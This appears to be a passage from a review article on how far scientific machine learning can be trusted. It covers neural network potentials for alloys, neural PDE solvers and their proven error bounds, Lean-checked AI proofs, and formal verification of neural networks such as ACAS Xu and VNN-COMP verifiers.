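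The tasks are also harder than they sound. A carboxylic acid differs from an alcohol next to an aldehyde because the two halves change each other's electrons. Nourollah and colleagues acknowledge this kind of difference for the reverse task. Their molecules are small, contain only four elements and are modelled in a vacuum. But a chemist who fine-tunes a potential on one set of molecules and then simulates a slightly different set is doing much the same thing, and could not have detected the problem from accuracy on the first set.

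### Alloys, and errors in the reference

Hart and Pursley's results for metals are much better. They tested 14 general-purpose potentials on 1.45 million alloy structures from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the potentials had been trained on. For each structure, they compared the predicted formation energy (the energy gained or lost when the pure elements combine) with AFLOW's value.

The study first measured how well DFT databases agree with each other. Between any two of three databases, including AFLOW, the typical difference was 6 to 8 meV per atom, but very large differences for a few structures raised the average to 16 to 30 meV per atom. No potential can be shown to be more accurate than this level of agreement. After a correction for each element's reference energy, the best potential agreed with AFLOW slightly more closely than a second DFT database did, and four others came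 within 7 meV per atom of that level.

Many of the potentials' apparent failures had other causes. The researchers found 15,278 structures on which eight potentials agreed with each other but not with the AFLOW database. Correcting the elements' reference energies reduced this to 10,861. A second database, Alexandria, contained 3,794 of these. Its data supported the potentials on 3,151 and confirmed that they were wrong on the other 643. The 7,067 structures not in Alexandria remain unsettled.

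Some of the potentials had trained on Alexandria, which could have biased the test in their favour. But when the researchers repeated it with six older potentials, only one of which had trained on any of Alexandria, the test still supported the potentials in 80% of cases. The method finds only mistakes that the potentials share, so 643 is not a total error count.

A similar check changed the ranking. When each potential first adjusted the atoms' positions, the leading one was ahead by 7 meV per atom. That potential predicts forces directly and had hardly moved the atoms. When all the potentials were scored on identical positions, its lead shrank to 0.4 meV per atom.

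The eight potentials trained mainly on OMat24 had average errors 5 to 12 meV per atom higher on structures absent from their training data than on structures in it. For nearly stable alloys, which matter most in a search for new materials, the increase was at most 3 meV per atom. Accuracy fell far less than on the carbon-chain tasks, probably because nearly every "new" alloy has close chemical relatives in the training data. Distinguishing between structures with the same composition is still difficult. The best potential identified the lowest-energy structure 59% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

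### Where the potentials already work

Husistein and Reiher (2026), in *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, expect neural network potentials to replace density functional theory (DFT) as chemists' main tool in less than a decade. Good examples support this prediction. One potential, without retraining for the task, predicted the pressures at which silica changes from one form to another, in good agreement with experiment. Another predicted the vibrations of about 10,000 semiconductors with errors smaller than the difference between two common versions of DFT. The smallest version of Meta's UMA, trained on half a billion structures, generally matches or beats specialised potentials in areas from catalysts to molecular crystals.

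The known weaknesses are mostly in areas with little training data. Potentials trained on bulk solids perform worse on surfaces, and all the potentials in one comparison needed fine-tuning to predict how strongly nitrogen compounds stick to nickel and ruthenium. Some potentials were inaccurate even for two atoms pulled apart or pushed together. Developers of later potentials addressed this by adding such pairs to the training data.

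## Differential equations and mathematical proofs, where each answer can be checked

Researchers can check a network's solution to a differential equation without knowing the true solution, by inserting it into the equation and measuring how well it fits. This is a better check than exists for neural potentials, because researchers can test those only against reference calculations, which contain mistakes of their own. A computer program can confirm every step of a mathematical proof.

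A differential equation describes how a quantity changes from place to place or over time. The heat equation for a thin metal rod,

∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²,

means that the temperature u at a point rises when the points around it are warmer on average, at a rate that depends on the material constant κ. Similar equations describe sound, air flow and the bending of bridges. Most practical cases have no exact formula for the solution, so engineers use numerical solvers. These programs divide the object into cells and calculate the changes in small time steps. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but take longer.

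### Networks as solvers

A physics-informed network takes a position and a time and outputs a temperature, v(x, t). Its training needs no solved examples. At many sample points, a program computes the residual, the amount by which v fails to satisfy the equation,

residual = ∂v/∂t − κ ∂²v/∂x²,

and adjusts the weights to make the average squared residual small. It does the same for errors in the starting temperatures and at the ends of the rod. A different starting temperature usually requires a new training run. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, describe such networks as orders of magnitude slower than standard solvers, and add that training often fails to reach a reasonable answer even on toy problems. The networks have had some success with the reverse task of inferring unknown properties, such as κ, from measurements.

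A neural operator instead learns from many problems that a numerical solver has already solved. Its input is a whole function, such as the starting temperature along the rod, and its output is the solution. The Fourier neural operator, a common design, splits the input into waves, drops the shortest and mixes the rest using learned weights. It repeats this over several layers. After training, it solves a new problem in one quick pass.

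A neural network trained to solve differential equations isn't guaranteed to work on inputs unlike its training examples. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) reports that the networks tested had not learned the true rule for solving the equations behind their data. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) trained a network to predict how waves spread from fairly smooth starting shapes. When they tested it on a wider range of shapes, it did worst on those with many fine ripples. A numerical solver may need smaller grid cells for such shapes, but it applies the same equation to every shape.

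### Whether the networks are faster

Speed is the main reason to use a network when a reliable solver exists. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid flow and related problems, not counting physics-informed networks. They judged that 60 of these (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning that the comparison broke at least one of two rules:

- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
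- Compare with a numerical method that is efficient for that equation.

Researchers often break the first rule by timing the solver at the high accuracy they used to make the training data. On a two-dimensional grid, doubling both the cell width and the time step cuts the work about eightfold, so doing this three times makes the solver about 512 times faster but less accurate. A network that runs 500 times faster than the original solver therefore has no speed advantage if it is no more accurate than the coarser one.

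McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the network. The most cited of the 76 papers was among the three where the new baseline did not beat the network. The ten were not a random sample, since most came from highly cited papers on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, for which very efficient solvers exist.

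Later work supports a smaller advantage for networks. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared neural operators with well-chosen solvers on water seeping through the ground, a swirling two-dimensional flow, and air pressure on the surface of a car. At low to moderate accuracy, the networks ran substantially faster in all three cases. At high accuracy, the solvers did better in all three, and adding training data or enlarging the networks helped less and less.

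The advantage had a different source each time. For the seeping water, the network's arithmetic suited modern chips better, though the network did at least as much arithmetic as the solver. For the swirling flow, the network replaced many small time steps with a few large ones, which can let errors build up quickly in long predictions. For the car, the network predicted only the pressure on the surface, while the solver computed the air flow all around the car. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) coarsened the numerical solvers until their accuracy matched the network's, and found the network about twice as fast on the heat equation and four times as fast on an equation for material carried along by a current.

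Huang and Stuart left out the cost of making the training data and training the network. If a user needs many solutions, these costs pay off after

N = (data cost + training cost) / (solver's cost per solution − network's cost per solution).

Suppose training a neural network to solve differential equations takes two hours and needs 1,000 solved examples, and the network then takes 0.1 seconds per solution. It saves time overall after about 1,700 solutions if the alternative is a solver that takes ten seconds, but only after 74,000 if the alternative is a better solver that takes 0.2 seconds. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) repeated the tests of one published neural solver and found that it would need about 16 million solutions to save time overall, even when counting only the network's own computation for each one. When each solution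 was timed from start to finish, the neural solver never saved time. Its mean squared errors were also 2 to 40 times as large as the original study had reported, except in trivial cases.

### Bounding the error without knowing the solution

A fast but unreliable solver can still be useful if checking its answers is cheap. Take the equation

−u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0,

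which describes how far a stretched string sags under a load f. Let v be any approximation with v(0) = v(1) = 0, and let r = −v″ − f be its residual. The error e = v − u is zero at both ends, and subtracting the two equations gives

−e″ = r.

The error therefore equals the sag that the residual would cause if it were a load. Suppose that r stays between −0.08 and 0.08 everywhere. A constant load of 0.08 causes the sag

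w(x) = 0.04 x(1 − x).

The second derivative of w − e is r − 0.08, which is never positive. A curve that never bends upwards and is zero at both ends can't dip below zero, so e ≤ w. The same argument for w + e gives −e ≤ w. The largest value of w is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, at the midpoint, so the approximation is within 0.01 of the true solution everywhere. In general, the error is at most one eighth of the largest residual, whatever method produced v.

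The bound on the residual has to hold at every point, and a physics-informed network's training only measures the residual at sample points. Suppose the samples are the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, and the residual is

r(x) = 16 sin²(100πx).

This residual is exactly zero at every sample point, but solving −e″ = r gives an error of 1 in the middle of the string. Checking the residual only at the sample points doesn't show how large it is between them.

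A limit on how fast the residual can change closes the gaps. If its slope is never steeper than B and the samples are a distance h apart, no point is more than h/2 from a sample, so

largest residual ≤ largest sampled residual + Bh/2.

If the sampled residuals are at most 0.03, the slope is at most 10 and h = 0.01, then the residual is at most 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 everywhere, and the error is again at most 0.01. The slope of the misleading residual above reaches about 5,000, so the same formula gives an error bound of about 3, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

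### Verified bounds for trained networks

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, turned this idea into algorithms for the heat and wave equations. They divide space and time into small boxes and use the network's weights to calculate how much its derivatives can vary within each box. This gives a proven upper bound on the average size of the residual, which a known inequality converts into a bound on the error:

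size of error ≤ C × (mismatch at the start + size of residual).

Checking afterwards is necessary because training offers no such guarantee. As with image reconstruction, some problems have a good network that no algorithm can reliably find.

The table shows some of their results. The heat bounds cover the average error in the temperature and its slopes, and the wave bounds use a stricter measure.

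| Equation | Space dimensions | Boxes | Residual, estimated | Residual, proven bound | Error, proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 | 250,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.005 |
| Heat | 3 | over 500 million | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.006 |
| Wave | 1 | 250,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.028 |
| Wave | 3 | 1 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0107 | 0.040 |

For the rod, the error is proven to be below 1% of the typical size of the starting temperature. The networks were trained in the ordinary way on sample points, so a solver that doesn't guarantee accuracy can still produce an answer whose error has a proven limit.

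The table also shows that the computation needed grows with the number of dimensions. In one dimension, 250,000 boxes give a bound almost equal to the estimate. In three dimensions, the bound for the wave equation is more than three times the estimate even with a billion boxes. The algorithm shrinks the boxes until the bound falls below the user's tolerance. It may never stop, even if the answer is accurate enough, because the inequality itself can give too large a bound. The tests used box-shaped regions and simple starting conditions for which textbooks give the exact solution. Haugen and colleagues argue that boxes can cover other shapes too.

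The method also needs a known and reasonably small C. In a chaotic flow, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, C has to be about 1,000 for a ten-day prediction and about a billion for a thirty-day one, and a bound that loose is useless. The residual cannot show whether the equation describes the real object, so an engineer who enters the wrong κ will get the wrong temperature even from a perfect solution.

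### A warning signal instead of a bound

Some predictions have no equation to check against, such as a humidity forecast made from satellite data. For these cases, Raonić and colleagues propose a score that they call a certificate, although it doesn't guarantee anything about the output. They train a second network, a diffusion model, to estimate how probable a combination of input and output is under the training data. For a new input x, the first network makes its prediction y, and the second estimates

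log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x).

The first term is low when the input is unusual, and the second is low when the prediction doesn't fit the input. An alarm based only on unusual inputs would miss predictions that don't fit. The method flags a prediction if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of some training examples. If those scores followed a normal distribution, the method would also flag about 7% of predictions on ordinary inputs.

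In tests on waves, fluid flow, humidity and brain tumour scans, low scores coincided with large errors. The link between them rests on an approximate calculation that Raonić and colleagues call heuristic. A user can therefore use the score to choose which predictions to recompute with a slower method, but a high score doesn't prove that a prediction is accurate. Where the equation is known, the residual is a more direct test.

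### What the proof checker Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. A core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. A person can easily find out whether the code uses extra axioms or "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing step. The kernel can contain bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one, but Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that can also run a proof through a second kernel.

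Lean has confirmed proofs far longer than anyone could read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

A shorter example shows more clearly what such a check covers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways to turn a square table of numbers into one number. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d),

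determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

For larger tables, both are sums of products with one entry from each row and column, but about half the terms in the determinant have a minus sign. Those signs allow cancellations, so a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table in roughly n³ steps. The theorem states that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that any method using only additions and multiplications needs at least about

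e^(c (ln n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof gives the same with 5/4 instead of 4/3. Any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰, equals e^(100 ln n), and (ln n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of ln n. The number of operations therefore grows faster than any power of n. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ.

Aaronson notes that the Lean versions certify these proofs to a standard well above what journals normally require. Recent retractions are evidence that this matters. Last October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It has since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of those had a Lean version.

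### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can't determine whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. The permanent is hard to compute only in number systems where 1 + 1 is not 0. If 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, gives the title of Anthropic's paper as "VP ≠ VNP over every field", which includes fields where 1 + 1 = 0. The claim in the title can still hold there, because VNP also contains other formulas, which can be hard where the permanent is easy. A reader therefore needs to know which statement the code contains, and how it defines a field, a computation and its length.

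Some mistakes in a statement come to light because they make it impossible to prove. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean will accept no proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the definition of a computation accidentally left out multiplication, it would be trivial to show that no computation produces the permanent, and Lean would accept the proof.

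An expert can read the formal statement of many theorems in minutes, but some theorems need definitions that the standard library lacks. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The code may also prove less than the paper does. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

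Even a correct formal theorem doesn't validate the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. Asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but the original argument was still wrong.

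Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and uses a different argument. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they point out that Lean confirms the theorem and not each step in the paper, so mathematicians who want to reuse a step have to check it separately.

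They may also have to work out why the theorem is true. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to some problems, had a Lean version before anyone understood it. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks studying the proof with other experts before explaining it in public talks.

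### What a check costs

Checking an answer takes little work when the test is much simpler than the search. One multiplication confirms the factors of a large number, however long they took to find, and a short calculation bounds the error for the string.

Checking a proof takes more computing power as the problem grows. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Xena describes running out of memory when trying to check them on an ordinary machine. The check succeeded on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Writing a formal proof can also take a lot of work on steps that people consider obvious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can quickly combine a few simple yes-or-no tests. This step is very complicated to formalise, though the 2025 post that first explained the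 proof hadn't mentioned it. Language models now do much of this work, and OpenAI released a Lean proof of a major result in the same area soon after the post was drafted.

Some checks are impossible. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation in every case. This is a worst-case result, and people can still compare an individual statement with its translation. Missing information is a harder limit, since no calculation on an MRI image can recover a detail that the scanner didn't register. Other answers have to be used before anyone can check them. If a network has to steer an aircraft away from a collision within seconds, engineers need evidence about its behaviour before the flight.

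## Aircraft collision avoidance and proofs about the network itself

Researchers have proved statements about the neural networks in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system meant to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. These small networks determine when the drone should turn. Each has only five inputs, so a program can prove that a statement holds for every situation within a given range instead of testing a sample of situations.

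### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the table at more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. To replace it, developers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

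Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and angles vary continuously, so no number of tests covers them all. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. For each one, their program, Reluplex, searched for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the search proves that the property holds. The table shows seven of the ten.

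| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
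| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | Violated by the 1 network tested |

Reluplex proved the other three properties for one network each. The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was wrong. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

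### Why proofs are hard

The networks are built from units called ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A network with two of them is enough to show the difficulty. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The simplest way to bound the output is to pass ranges through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, since the output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is never more than 1. The calculation overestimates because it treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they can't both be positive.

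Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first is 0 and the second is at most 1. So the output never exceeds 1.

With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, which for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For inputs that are 0 or 1, for example,

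1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A method that quickly verified every network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle made of such conditions, and nobody knows a method that does.

Most real networks are easier than the worst case. Reluplex first tries to repair a candidate solution step by step, and splits on a ReLU only if five repairs to it have not resolved it. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the signs of all the others were often fixed.

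### Better bounds and fewer splits

Newer verifiers, as such programs are called, reduce the number of splits by using better bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the most successful one, α,β-CROWN. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

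αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the upper lines for the two ReLUs gives

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. With α = 1 for one ReLU and α = 0 for the other, the lower bound is −1. With the same α for both, the lower bound is 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes much as training adjusts weights.

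Straight lines aren't always enough. Suppose that the output is instead

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.2. Its true maximum is 1, but ranges give a bound of 2 and the lines give x₁ + 0.5, which can reach 1.5. A method called branch and bound then splits the problem, but only where the bound is still too high:

1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and the line for the second gives at most 1. This case is finished.
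2. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the bound is still 1.5, so the program splits again on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1.
3. If that sum is positive or zero, the output is 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If it is negative, the output is x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1.

The proof needs three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can remove very many cases at once. The β in the verifier's name refers to additional adjustable numbers used to include each case's condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in the calculation of the bounds. Graphics chips make these calculations fast.

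### How large a network can be

VNN-COMP 2026 tested 13 verifiers. α,β-CROWN came first in the main track and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 with no recorded errors. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

Three verifiers, including these two, settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question, finding that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of the first property. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, but splitting is still essential. A deliberately simple verifier that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 cases.

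| Networks | Adjustable parameters | Questions settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Two CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to prove things about. Some VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, so the inputs to most ReLUs keep the same sign. The transformer questions allow every value to change by 1/255, and their designers had removed any that a simple method could prove. Transformers also multiply values together, and products are harder to bound than ReLUs.

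None of the networks in the main track is close to a modern chatbot. The one language benchmark uses networks with about 4,000 parameters, which classify sentences that another model has already turned into 30 numbers each. For each sentence, the verifier checks whether every point in a box around the sentence's rewordings gets the same class. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, at least one point got a different class.

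### Certified accuracy beside attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that a network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. Konstantin Kaulen contributed state-of-the-art networks that he had trained to make proofs about them easier to the competition. The table compares two of them with the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that leads the attack-based leaderboard. For Kaulen's networks, the last column adds the photographs on which α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

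| CIFAR-10 network | Limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaulen | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Kaulen | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.68% | – | 73.71% (by attack) |

At 8/255, the robust accuracy of Kaulen's network is known to within 1.34 percentage points, provided the verifier is correct, so the proofs for this network are almost as good as they could be. The main drawback comes from the training, which leaves the network misclassifying 43% of ordinary photographs. The network in the last row is probably far more robust, but nobody can prove how robust it is.

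### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network, so it works at any size. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The user adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. If the top class has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

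R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the most common answer. Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution.

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Since 0.99 = Φ(2.326) and 0.01 = Φ(−2.326), the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The proof uses a limit on how much the noisy copies can change when the photograph does. If an answer has probability Φ(a), moving the photograph by a distance r can't lower this below Φ(a − r/σ) or raise it above Φ(a + r/σ). The runner-up can therefore match the top answer's probability only when r/σ reaches 2.326, which happens at r of about 1.16.

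Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the user estimates them from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, that answer's probability is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius grows only to 1.91. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers only the majority vote, not the original network. Each answer also takes thousands of runs of the network.

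In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier and reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet for changes up to a Euclidean length of 0.5. This is impressive for a task with a thousand classes, but it covers only small changes. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a photograph equally can shift each one by only a third of an intensity step within that limit.

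### When the verifier is wrong

A proof from a faulty verifier can be worse than no proof, because people may rely on it. In VNN-COMP, one new verifier gave 955 wrong or invalid answers. Its developer blames this partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Two established verifiers gave 94 and 58 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it, but exposing a false proof requires finding a real counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every question with a known counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal faulty verifiers.

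Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built test questions with known answers. One of their methods places the function

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

in front of each input of an arbitrary network. It equals t for every x between a and b, so all the allowed inputs become the same point and the output can't change, however complicated the rest of the network is. In another test, they calculated the exact size of the smallest harmful perturbation and set the limit to 99.9% of it. Several verifiers then reported counterexamples that don't exist. With limits slightly above the exact size, a bug in one popular verifier produced false proofs of robustness, which its developers have since fixed.

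Rounding causes some of these errors. Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers store each number with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't guarantee correct results. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to find adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

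VNN-COMP now requires a counterexample to satisfy the limits on the input exactly. If the output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, the verifier gets full points, but its counterexample doesn't refute another verifier's proof. A more thorough approach is to check the program that will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) offers 912 pieces of code with known answers for testing this approach.

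Another remedy is to make verifiers output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built such a checker for the verifier Marabou. In the two-input example, to show that x₁ − x₂ can't exceed 1, the proof only has to list the inequalities x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0, and the checker adds them up. The same idea makes Lean's mathematical proofs trustworthy. VNN-COMP's organisers would like to eventually require such proofs from every verifier.

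### What the proof leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, a formal language that more than a dozen verifiers use to express such properties. It suits ACAS Xu, where an intruder counts as distant if its distance is above some number. But there is no such formula for "is a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, which is why people use networks to recognise pedestrians.

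Researchers therefore usually prove that the answer stays the same near particular labelled photographs, which proves nothing about new ones. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that no classifier with continuous inputs and at least two possible answers can be robust everywhere. Their simplest example is a classifier with one input, which switches from class 0 to class 1 when the input reaches about 0.69. However small the allowed change, some inputs just below that value are close enough for the change to switch their class.

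One partial solution is to put an image generator in front of the network. In a VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can then check that the estimate stays close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases, and the property failed in 12 of them. A proof that the property holds covers only images that the generator can draw, which may not include fog or a dirty lens.

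The proofs about ACAS Xu also cover only what the network does with the five numbers it receives. If a sensor reports twice the true distance to an intruder, the network may give advice that suits the reported distance but not the true one. A proof over a range of distances can allow for a sensor error of known size, but not for an intruder that the sensors missed.

Katz and colleagues also leave open whether following the advice avoids collisions, because that depends on how both aircraft move. Some newer benchmarks include the motion. In one, the verifier has to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable, and the two leading verifiers settled all 80 questions. The model of the drone's motion is a small network trained to imitate the physics, so the proof applies to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

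### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation rules for machine learning were still unfinished in late 2026. In response to the EU's AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the requirements will depend on how much authority a system has and how much it affects safety.

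In a summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions the developer has said it is for. The evidence includes verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring, and checks that the training data are of good quality and represent those conditions. Declaring a domain helps with distribution shift because developers must state where their evidence applies, but it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will detect when it leaves the domain.

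The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, published in 2021, surveys assessment methods. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to choose, apply and manage formal methods, which include proofs like those in this section. The standard describes how to assess robustness but leaves developers and regulators to decide how much is enough.

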